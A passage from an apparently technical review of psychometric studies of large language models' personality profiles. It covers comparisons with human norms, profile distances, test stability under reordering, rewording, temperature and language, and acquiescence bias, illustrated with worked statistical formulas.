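People also tend to describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious, so a score above the midpoint doesn't make a model unusual. Shao and colleagues therefore compared their models with 603,322 people who had taken the same Big Five questionnaire online. They used a standardised difference:

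z = (model's average score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means the model scored one human standard deviation above the average person. The models were generally above the human average on every trait except extraversion, where the two groups overlapped most. The gap was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. The models' scores also varied less than people's. The comparison is rough because an AI and a person may understand the same item differently.

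### A study that found high neuroticism

The main exception is *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models with eleven questionnaires in Russian, covering personality, anxiety, depression, aggression and attachment. Ten of the models have open weights: DeepSeek-R1, V3.1 and V4-Flash, Gemma 3n and Gemma 4, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The others are ten OpenAI models and two Russian ones, Alice and GigaChat. Almost all of the 22 scored high for neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, which has yes-or-no answers. Gemma 3n and GigaChat scored highest. Twelve of the 22 scored as introverts, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli had found extraversion in nearly all of their models.

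The prompt may account for much of this. It began by telling the model that it was a human taking a psychological questionnaire, and asked it to imagine typical situations. The results are therefore not quite default profiles, because an ordinary human is also a persona, though a minimal one. A model answering as a typical human might admit to lying awake worrying, while one answering as an AI can deny it. The language and the questionnaire also differed from those in most other studies, and each model received the whole questionnaire at once. Fedorinina and colleagues could test the prompt's effect by running the same Russian items without the opening sentence.

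Other results in the same study look more like the usual profile. Of the 21 models that completed a questionnaire on attachment, 17 were mainly "secure", meaning comfortable with closeness and trust. The exceptions were GigaChat and three open models (Gemma 3n and the two gpt-oss models). Eighteen of the 22 models had raised scores on a lie scale, a set of items designed to catch people trying to look good. Three of the four that didn't were open models (the two gpt-oss models and Kimi K2.5).

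Fedorinina and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. Many of the explanations described an imaginary, emotionally balanced person, which is hard to reconcile with the high neuroticism scores. The explanation OpenAI's o4-mini generated for one set of answers was that it had no real self on which to base a preference, so it always chose 1. A model's account of its own answers may be wrong, but if this one was right, those answers were uninformative about the model's personality.

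In a second experiment, 15 volunteers answered the questionnaires and then gave them to the chatbot they normally used, in an app that could remember earlier conversations. The correlation between each volunteer's scores and their chatbot's, across 40 scales, ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Fedorinina and colleagues suggest that chatbots partly take on their users' traits. But most people and most models score low on the same scales and high on the same others, so almost any volunteer's profile would correlate with almost any chatbot's. A more useful test would be whether volunteers' scores correlate more strongly with those of their own chatbots than with those of other volunteers' chatbots.

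### Measuring how far apart two profiles are

To say that two models have different profiles, researchers need a measure of difference. The simplest is the Euclidean distance. They take the difference on each trait, square it, add up the squares and take the square root:

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

Bhandari and colleagues published the average scores behind their comparison, so anyone can calculate the distances. These are the scores of two of their Llama models on two questionnaires:

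| Questionnaire | Model | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP-NEO, 60 items | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| IPIP-NEO, 60 items | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.18 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Mini-IPIP, 20 items | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Mini-IPIP, 20 items | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

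The distance between the two models' profiles is 0.16 on the IPIP-NEO, the smallest of any pair in the study, but 2.18 on the Mini-IPIP, the largest of any pair. The Mini-IPIP has only four items per trait, so one odd answer can change a score a lot. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on a single questionnaire.

Euclidean distance depends on the level of the scores as well as the pattern. If one model scores half a point lower than another on every trait, the distance between them is 1.12, even though both have the same high and low points. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two profiles, would be zero in this case. Shao and colleagues calculated both kinds, along with cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two profiles and ignores their overall size. Their questionnaires used different scales, so they first converted every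 score to a range from 0 to 1:

z = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Unless scores are first converted to a common scale, a questionnaire with a longer scale counts for more. This affected Bhandari and colleagues' results when they averaged each trait over five questionnaires, one with a seven-point scale and four with five-point scales, to find each model's "dominant" trait. They concluded that Llama 3 8B was mainly conscientious, Llama 3.1 8B mainly open and Llama 3.2 3B mainly agreeable. Without the seven-point questionnaire, openness scores highest in all three models, by at most 0.05. The different dominant traits are therefore poor evidence that these models have different personalities.

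Their measure of consistency, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a trait with a low average looks more variable than one with a high average and the same standard deviation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficient was nearly three times as high for neuroticism (33.7%) as for openness (12.4%), but the standard deviation across questionnaires was less than twice as high (0.88 versus 0.50).

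#### Clustering

With more than a few models, a list of distances becomes hard to read, and researchers often use hierarchical clustering to sort the models into groups. Each model starts as its own cluster. The program then repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. In Ward's method, which is the usual choice in these studies, it merges the pair that adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members, the added spread is

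n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B) × d²

where d is the distance between the averages of the two clusters. The result is a tree diagram called a dendrogram, in which the height of each join shows how different the merged clusters were.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, clustered six open models by their BFI-2 scores: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B, StripedHyena 7B and MythoMax 13B. Gemma and Mistral formed one cluster. Qwen and StripedHyena were at opposite ends of the tree diagram (dendrogram), which Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou misread as showing that they were the least alike. The order of models along the bottom of a dendrogram is partly arbitrary, because any branch can swap its left and right sides without changing the result. Only the height at which two models' branches join shows how different they are.

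Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also suggest that the clusters reflect the models' architecture, such as their attention mechanism and vocabulary size. But the six models also differ in training data and developer, so the clusters don't show which of these differences produced them, and the researchers accept that their analysis is not causal.

#### Effect size

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave each of six models the BFI-2 once at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They compared the scores using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether some models tend to rank higher than others. The models differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism, meaning that the differences on the other traits were larger than chance would produce. The size of such differences is measured separately, by an effect size.

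They don't give effect sizes, but these follow from their test statistic H by a formula that Shao and colleagues use:

ε² = (H − k + 1) / (N − k)

Here k is the number of models and N is the number of scores. ε² is 0 when the model makes no difference to the ranks and 1 when it fully explains them. With 6 models and 126 scores, ε² is 0.50 for agreeableness, 0.48 for conscientiousness, 0.44 for openness, 0.30 for extraversion and 0.04 for neuroticism. The first three are large effects. However, 21 runs of one model with the same prompt are not 21 separate respondents, and the answers changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.5. The figures describe how these six models answered one prompt, which told them to respond as if they were human.

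Shao and colleagues used a different effect size, partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS_model / (SS_model + SS_error)

SS_model is the variation between the models' averages, and SS_error is the variation between repeated runs of the same model in the same language. The models differed significantly on 19 of the 20 dimensions, or 18 with a rank-based test. The differences were largest for dominance, opposition to equality, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

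This measure can be high even when the models are very similar, because repeated runs of one model often give almost the same answers. Suppose two models average 4.0 and 4.1 over five runs each, and each model's runs have a standard deviation of only 0.02. SS_model is 0.025 and SS_error is 0.004, so η²ₚ is 0.86, a very high value for models only a tenth of a point apart. A result of 19 out of 20 therefore shows that the differences between models are repeatable, but not that they are large. Meyer and colleagues set out to include nearly every instruction-tuned open model of 1 to 70 billion parameters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They concluded that models' apparent profiles come largely from the way the profiles are measured.

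#### Recognising a model by its answers

Shao and colleagues could identify a model from which items it left unanswered, and more often from the answers it gave. They trained a classifier on four of the five runs and tested it on the remaining one. It identified the model correctly 81–83% of the time from the answers alone, and about 84% of the time when it also used which items were unanswered.

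This test was fairly easy because the classifier had been trained on four nearly identical runs from the same model in the same language. Testing across languages was harder. A classifier trained on English answers identified the models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and one trained on Chinese answers identified them from their English answers up to 73% of the time. These results are better evidence that each model has its own way of answering, but a few unusual answers can be enough to identify a model, and they don't necessarily reflect a trait.

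### Versions, families and developers

These studies tested different models with different questionnaires, so their scores can't go into a single ranking. Their main results are:

| Study | Models | Open-weight models | Questionnaires | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | 12 | All | 16Personalities test, BFI-44 | Mostly ENFJ; Mixtral INFJ, Mistral ESFJ, Vicuna ENTJ |
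| Bhandari and colleagues | 5 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | Five, reworded | Distances between models depend on the questionnaire |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | 6 | All | BFI-2 | Significant on every trait except neuroticism |
| *When Personality Meets Quantization* | 6 | All | MBTI | All ENFJ or ENTJ |
| Shao and colleagues | 9 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 | Seven, in Chinese and English | Significant on 19 of 20 dimensions |
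| Fedorinina and colleagues | 22 | Ten, from six developers | Eleven, in Russian | Neuroticism high in nearly all; attachment and lie scores vary |

Two versions of a model can have almost identical profiles or quite different ones, so knowing who developed a model is not enough to predict its profile. In Shao and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most similar profiles of any pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, both from Google, differed clearly, particularly on conscientiousness, emotional stability and attitudes to inequality.

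Kimi-K2 had the highest scores for dominance and opposition to equality, and most of the largest differences between pairs of models involved it. It was also less consistent between runs than the other models. DeepSeek-V3.2, the other open model, scored relatively high for respect for authority and for purity, a moral value concerned with disgust and sanctity.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also left the most items unanswered, at nearly 38%, compared with about 3% for the Claude models. These rates partly reflect the prompt's instruction to reply "N/A" to any item with no stable equivalent for an AI.

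All nine models also left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 skipped 34% in English and 6% in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3.2 skipped 45% and 31%. The models were most likely to skip items about sociability and emotions, and least likely to skip items about dominance or cruelty, where the acceptable answer is obvious. Since Shao and colleagues average whatever answers remain, a Big Five score for DeepSeek-V3.2 may be based on fewer items than the same score for Claude, and on different ones. That alone could explain some of the difference between the two profiles.

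Models built from the same base model can also behave differently. Mistral, NeuralChat and Dolphin all come from Mistral 7B, but Mistral never adopted an assigned type other than its own, while the other two did so more than half the time. La Cava and Tagarelli list SOLAR under Llama 2 because of its architecture, but they note in an appendix that its developers started from Mistral 7B's weights. The three models best at playing personas (SOLAR, NeuralChat and Dolphin) and the most rigid one (Mistral) therefore all derive from Mistral 7B. La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that later training made the difference, since each developer used its own data and methods, but they did not test this.

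Comparisons between countries rest on very little data. Shao and colleagues found that the three models from Chinese developers left 26% of items unanswered on average, compared with 7% for the six from elsewhere. They also tested for differences in scores by checking how many of the possible ways to choose three models from the nine gave a gap at least as large as the real one. There are only 84 ways, so no p-value could be below 1/84, or about 0.012. After a correction for testing 20 dimensions, at least five would have to reach that minimum for any to be significant at the usual 5% level. Shao and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and many more models would be needed to say whether a developer's country matters.

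## How far a profile moves when the test is given differently

Shao and colleagues could recognise nine models from their answers, so each model must have answered in much the same way from run to run. Tosato and colleagues, however, put "persistent instability" in the title of their paper. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because Shao and colleagues repeated the same prompts, while Tosato and colleagues changed the order or wording of the questions.

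Other studies that repeat a prompt also find fairly steady scores. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports giving the Big Five Inventory 20 times to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The standard deviations of the trait scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.39. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning altered this spread but hardly changed the average scores.

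Changing the prompt doesn't always make scores unstable. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023, extended to Llama 3.1 8B in later versions) tested the BFI-44 with different wordings, option labels, option orders and languages. None of these had an obvious overall effect on the scores. Nearly all the outliers came from settings with numbers as option labels, options in descending order, or questions in Arabic or Chinese.

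This is partly because the two studies measured different things. In *Revisiting the Reliability*, each data point is a set of five trait scores, and each trait score is an average of eight to ten answers. Tosato and colleagues mainly measure the spread of answers to a single question. If one answer rises from 4 to 5 and another falls from 4 to 3, both questions look unstable but the trait score stays the same.

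### The PERSIST experiments

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli had noticed by 2024 that personality scores were sensitive to the prompt. Tosato and colleagues point out that Gupta and colleagues did not measure how this sensitivity varied with a model's size or reasoning. Tosato's team set out to measure it with PERSIST (Personality Stability in Synthetic Text), a set of tests they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, and collected more than 2 million responses.

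The number of models depends on the experiment. The abstract gives 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models, which are not open. According to the text, the DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Claude models were used only in the reasoning experiment. That leaves 23 models for the other experiments, from Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 405B, which matches the totals in the tables for rewording and conversation history. Excluding only the gpt-oss and Claude models from the 29 gives 25, so the abstract's figure may come from an earlier version of the paper.

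Each model answered the 71 items of the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad. Tosato and colleagues told the model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, asked how much each statement applied to "you", and instructed it to answer with a single digit and not to overthink. Invalid answers were rare, and the researchers discarded at most 0.35% of the runs in any experiment.

Most of the experiments ran at temperature 0, so any variation had to come from the changes the researchers made, which were 250 random orders of the items and 100 rewordings of each one. Qwen3-235B wrote the rewordings, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. For every item they calculated the standard deviation of its answers across runs. They also calculated perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, which for a single answer with probability p is

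exp(−log p) = 1/p

An answer with a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

#### Larger models

Larger models gave steadier answers. They also scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three Dark Triad traits. Some of these scores were more extreme than people's typically are. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that these extreme scores could explain some of the steadiness, because scores near either end of the scale have less room to vary. On a five-point scale, answers with an average of m can have a standard deviation of at most √[(m − 1)(5 − m)]. This limit is 2 for an average of 3 and 0.87 for 4.8.

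Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. This is one of the paper's main findings, but it is based on very few models. The text lists only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, for the order experiment, although the chart also includes DeepSeek-V3.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is also not very large for a single answer. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Three standard deviations come to 0.9, which is less than the step from "Agree" to "Strongly Agree". This weakens Tosato and colleagues' warning that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could show up as sudden changes of behaviour in use. Small models are a more serious problem because their answers varied more.

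#### Order, wording and earlier answers

If each item were given in a separate conversation, all 250 orders would give identical results at temperature 0. The finding about order therefore applies when a model gets the whole questionnaire in one conversation, but not to most of the profiles in the last section, because La Cava and Tagarelli, Shao and colleagues, and others gave each item separately.

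Tosato and colleagues gave the reworded items with and without the model's earlier answers. Including those answers made the 19 models under 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. A large model may be better at matching what it has already said about itself. If so, its greater consistency within a conversation is not evidence of a more stable trait, because it could be equally consistent with different first answers.

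Rewording the statements had the opposite pattern to reordering them. It added significant variation beyond the effect of order in the four larger models, but not in the smaller ones. A large model whose profile changes little when the statements are reordered may therefore still be sensitive to their exact wording.

The paper reports p-values below 0.01 and 0.001 for these results on the four large models. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for which the lowest possible two-sided p-value with four pairs of numbers is 0.125, so they must have counted individual questions as separate observations. The results are therefore good evidence about these two Llamas and two Qwens, but weak evidence about large models in general.

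#### Reasoning

Tosato and colleagues found that models usually answered less consistently when they reasoned first, although they had expected that reasoning might make the answers more consistent. The two gpt-oss models became less consistent as their reasoning effort increased, and the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models were less consistent with reasoning than without it. Perplexity usually fell at the same time, because once a model has written several sentences in favour of agreeing, the digit 4 is almost certain to follow. The probability of that digit doesn't capture the uncertainty in the reasoning that led to it.

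Reasoning models work poorly at temperature 0, so the researchers ran this experiment at 0.6, both with and without reasoning. A model that answers directly makes one random choice, the digit, while a reasoning model may first make hundreds, any of which can change its line of reasoning. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from these random choices rather than from the order of the items. Repeating a single order many times at 0.6 would show how much. The DeepSeek comparison also involves two models with different training, V3 and R1, rather than one model with reasoning switched on and off.

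#### Items rewritten for models

The instability is unlikely to come mainly from items that were written for humans and make no sense for a chatbot. Tosato and colleagues tested this by rewriting both questionnaires to suit a chatbot. "Tends to find fault with others" became "Leans towards a critical tone", and an item about enjoying sex with near strangers became "Each interaction is purely transactional". Answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the old ones, and the models were less certain of the new answers.

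The rewriting changed what some items measure. For example, "Is generally trusting", which counts towards agreeableness, became "Tends to accept premises without question". Most people would call the original a virtue and the new version a fault. A difference in average scores between the two questionnaires would therefore be hard to interpret, but comparing their variability is still useful.

#### What the variation means

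Models varied less when told to answer as a teacher or a Buddhist monk than with the usual assistant prompt, and more when told to answer as a person with schizophrenia. Tosato and colleagues conclude that "misaligned" personas increase variability, but their appendix shows no significant increase for the antisocial persona, which seems the clearest example of a misaligned one.

They also suggest that current models lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, and contrast them with people, whose view of themselves is relatively stable. The experiments don't establish either point, because they don't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and no person took the test 250 times. The human figures in the charts show how much people differ from each other, not how much one person's answers would vary with the order of the questions.

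### Temperature

Temperature can change a model's average score as well as the spread of its scores. In the example two sections back, a model gave probabilities of .05, .10, .20, .40 and .25 to the answers 1 to 5. At temperature 0 its answer is always 4, and at temperature 1 its average answer is 3.70. At temperature 2 the probabilities become proportional to the square roots of the original ones, which gives about .11, .15, .21, .30 and .24, and the average falls to 3.41. As the temperature rises further, the average approaches 3, the score when all five answers are equally likely. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, its average moves much less, which may be why the averages of the three OpenAI models hardly changed.

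Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou tested six open models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and extraversion increased (r = 0.50). Temperature accounted for about 35% of the variation in neuroticism and 25% in extraversion. The other three traits showed no significant trend.

These correlations seem to come from just 21 points, each an average over the six models. The paper reports that the correlation of −0.19 for agreeableness wasn't significant, but with all 126 scores it would have been significant at the 5% level. Because the points are averages, one or two unusual models could have produced the trends. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suspect that the effect differs between models.

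They connect the result to creativity, since higher temperatures make text more varied and human studies they cite found that creative people tended to be more extraverted and less neurotic. But there is no evidence that choosing randomly from 1 to 5 has much to do with creativity. The drift towards 3 could explain both trends more simply if the models started above 3 for neuroticism and below 3 for extraversion. This is the reverse of the usual default profile, but the prompt told the models to respond as if they were human, and Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism with a similar instruction.

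#### Can six models show an effect of architecture?

The results for two of the six models count against Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's suggestion that the clusters partly reflect architecture. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use the same form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, and by the paper's figures their vocabularies are similar in size, at about 128,000 and 131,000 tokens. Yet Mistral clustered with Gemma, which has a different form of attention and a vocabulary more than twice as large, while Llama was closest to StripedHyena.

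Six models can't settle whether architecture affects how far a profile moves, because they also differ in training data and developer. Researchers would need several models with each architecture, all trained on the same data and in the same way, including the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and developers rarely publish such sets.

### Language

Translating a questionnaire changes every word of it, and some models' scores change a good deal as a result. In *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers in China gave the 60-item BFI-2 to five chatbots in English and Chinese. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, which also took the test in French. Each took it 30 times in each language. According to a Hungarian news report, PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más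 személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, these were two of the openness scores:

| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

The two scores moved in opposite directions. If the Chinese items were simply harder to agree with than the English ones, both should have fallen. A poor translation could still be part of the cause, but the models must also have responded to it differently. The researchers also found differences on other traits. Each chatbot was fairly consistent within a language, and the chatbots generally described themselves as cooperative, reliable and emotionally stable.

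A different profile in Chinese doesn't necessarily mean that a model has taken on a Chinese personality. The profiles didn't closely match those of people in the countries where the chatbots' developers are based. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) also criticises a similar idea from a study in which GPT and Ernie gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English. It repeated the tests with a broader set of models and argued that these tendencies were by-products of the particular models and tasks.

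Results from Shao and colleagues are also hard to explain as a single cultural shift. GPT-5.4's scores changed least between English and Chinese, while those of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and both Gemini models changed more. On average, scores in Chinese were higher for extraversion, dominance, loyalty and respect for authority, and lower for agreeableness, emotional stability, openness and fairness. But switching to Chinese could raise a score in one model and lower it in another. A limited set of items accounted for much of the change.

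*Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) gave one GPT model the same questionnaire in nine languages, and its scores varied both between languages and within them. Comparing scores from two equally good translations into the same language would help show whether a difference between languages is due to language itself. If the scores differ as much between those translations as they do between languages, the cause may be the wording of particular items.

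### When a ranking can be trusted

Suppose model A scores 0.2 points higher than model B on extraversion, and reordering the items moves the scores by 0.3. The difference between the models could still be meaningful, depending on what the 0.3 refers to.

If 0.3 is the standard deviation of single answers, as in PERSIST, the trait score is steadier than that because it averages several answers. For m items whose answers each have a standard deviation of σ and an average correlation of ρ across orders, the standard deviation of the trait score is

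s = σ × √[(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m]

Extraversion has eight items in the BFI-44. If their answers vary independently, ρ is 0 and s is 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. If all eight move together, ρ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce s, which stays at 0.3. The actual value may lie between 0.11 and 0.3, because in a shared conversation an early answer can influence several later ones.

Averaging over R random orders reduces the error further, to s/√R. A comparison involves two such errors, one for each model, so if they are independent and equally large, the standard error of the difference is

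SE = √2 × s / √R

The table gives the chance that A scores above B if A's true average is 0.2 higher and the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the trait score | Orders per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.42 | 68% |
| 0.30 | 18 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 250 | 0.03 | Over 99.9% |

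With one run per model, the ranking is uncertain. With 18 random orders each, the gap between the models' averages is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With 250 orders there is almost no doubt about the ranking, because each model's average is measured very precisely even though its individual answers vary as much as before.

The same calculation works for the three OpenAI models in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and GPT-4o 4.12. With 20 runs each and standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.32, the standard error of the difference is 0.08, so the gap of 0.57 is about seven times as large. For extraversion, the gap is only 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, so the ranking could easily be the other way round.

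This method covers only the things that varied between runs. A researcher who runs 250 orders of one set of wordings has still tested only one set of wordings. Another set might lower A's score by 0.3 without changing B's, and A would then come second however many orders the researcher tried. To check for this, the researcher can give both models the same several sets of wordings, calculate the gap between their scores for each set, and see whether it usually has the same sign. A set that shifts both scores equally doesn't change the gap.

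Whether ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 scores higher for openness depends on the language of the test. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.36 higher in English, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.78 higher in Chinese. More runs would measure each gap more precisely, but they wouldn't produce a single ranking for both languages.

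## Answers that follow the scale instead of the question

With enough runs, a researcher can measure the gap between two models very precisely and still not know what causes it. A model that tends to answer 4 whatever the statement is will get almost the same score every time. Psychologists call this kind of tendency a response bias. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, or agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

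Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. They scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of a 50-item IPIP questionnaire separately and subtracted one average from the other. Among about a million people, the difference averaged close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of the people, and 1.5 for the other two models.

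Three models are too few to show how much such a bias contributes to differences between models. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open, and concluded that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models in Big Five scores, compared with 9–16% among people.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues start from a simple model of how a respondent answers an item:

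x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

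Over many items, the noise mostly averages out. If F is the mean answer to the forward items and R is the mean answer to the reverse items before any reverse scoring, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.0 and a raw reverse mean of 3.6 on an extraversion scale. Its trait level is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The forward items alone would give a score of 4.0, clearly extraverted, while the reverse items alone would give 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which is introverted. The gap of 1.6 between the two scores is twice the bias. Sühr and colleagues measured this same gap, so their figures of 0.6 and 1.5 correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75.

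To find out what makes respondents differ from one another, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across all of them. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R and the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and ρ is positive. The covariance of F and R is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each mean has a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ² once the noise has averaged out, so

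ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The share is 0 when ρ is −1, half when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is +1.

### Models and people on the same 300 items

The IPIP-NEO-300 suits this test because 40–60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people from a public archive. The bias shares below are derived from the correlations.

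| Trait | ρ, models | Bias share, models | ρ, people | Bias share, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | 87% | −.73 | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | 82% | −.74 | 13% |
| Extraversion | +.81 | 90% | −.75 | 13% |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | 81% | −.69 | 16% |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | 84% | −.82 | 9% |

People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool. But models that gave higher ratings to statements like the one about worrying also tended to give higher ratings to statements like the one about keeping cool.

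The five models that gave one number to all 300 items are the extreme case. Their F and R are equal, so their trait level is exactly 3 and any departure from 3 in their answers is bias. Four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the fifth, TildeOpen-30b, has about 30 billion. Without these five, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, which still gives bias shares of 78–87%. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since no correlation changed by more than .08 when Meyer and colleagues left out every reverse-keyed item that contained a negation.

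Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25, depending on the trait. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with 46 models the threshold is about .29 in either direction, so a modest effect of model size remains possible.

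The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias was the same as people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about double on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of everyone's answers to remove noise, which makes people look even steadier. But averaging also cancels out the opposite biases of people who lean towards agreeing and people who lean towards disagreeing, so it isn't a fair standard for a single model.

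*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason to doubt that size is a good guide. The researchers gave six models 120 IPIP items on a seven-point scale and published an index of how well answers to forward and reverse items agreed. Converted back into points, the average gap was 4.7 out of a possible 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.0 for GLM-4-9B, an open model of about the same size. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much more capable, had gaps of about 1.9 to 2.3.

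### High reliability from biased answers

Researchers often support a model's profile by reporting high internal consistency, usually measured with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them, and a value of about .7 generally counts as adequate. But response bias can also make items correlate. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, a model that leans towards 4 will score above one that leans towards 2 on every item, whatever the items are about.

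Meyer and colleagues checked this on the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks, which 1,507 people had also completed. Some of the 24 were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. A task can have reverse-keyed items too, if the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B.

Across the 29 tasks, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less the models' answers to different items correlated with each other. The correlation between that share and the average inter-item correlation was −.95 for the models and much weaker for people, at −.41. When all or nearly all the items were forward-keyed, the models' answers correlated at .61 on average, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. When the keying was balanced, their answers hardly correlated at all, and alpha on one task was −.52.

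The response model predicts this pattern. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items on a long scale, the average correlation between items after reverse scoring is roughly

[σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²] / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_ε²)

When a scale has no reverse-keyed items, variation in bias raises its consistency as much as variation in the trait does. When half the items are reverse-keyed, bias cancels out and only the trait can make the items agree. The scales with many reverse-keyed items also cover different subjects from those with few, which might explain part of the fall in the models' consistency, but people's consistency fell much less on the same scales.

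The result also held when Meyer and colleagues changed the procedure. They varied whether a model could see earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its token scores, and which end of the scale came first. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions and was about the same in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

Contreras got values of alpha between .930 and .974 from items written for chatbots, about half of them reverse-keyed in the original pool. It is hard to tell whether this is a counterexample, because he set the direction of each item by the sign of its loading in a factor analysis, that is, by whether it rose or fell with the rest of its group. If a bias made forward and reverse items rise together, this method would count them as agreeing. Comparing those signs with the direction he originally wrote each item in would show whether the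 models followed the content.

### How much of a score is bias

The figure of 81–90% is easy to misread. It describes how models differ in their raw answers to forward and reverse items, and reverse scoring removes some of the bias before anyone sees a profile. Under the response model, the final trait score is
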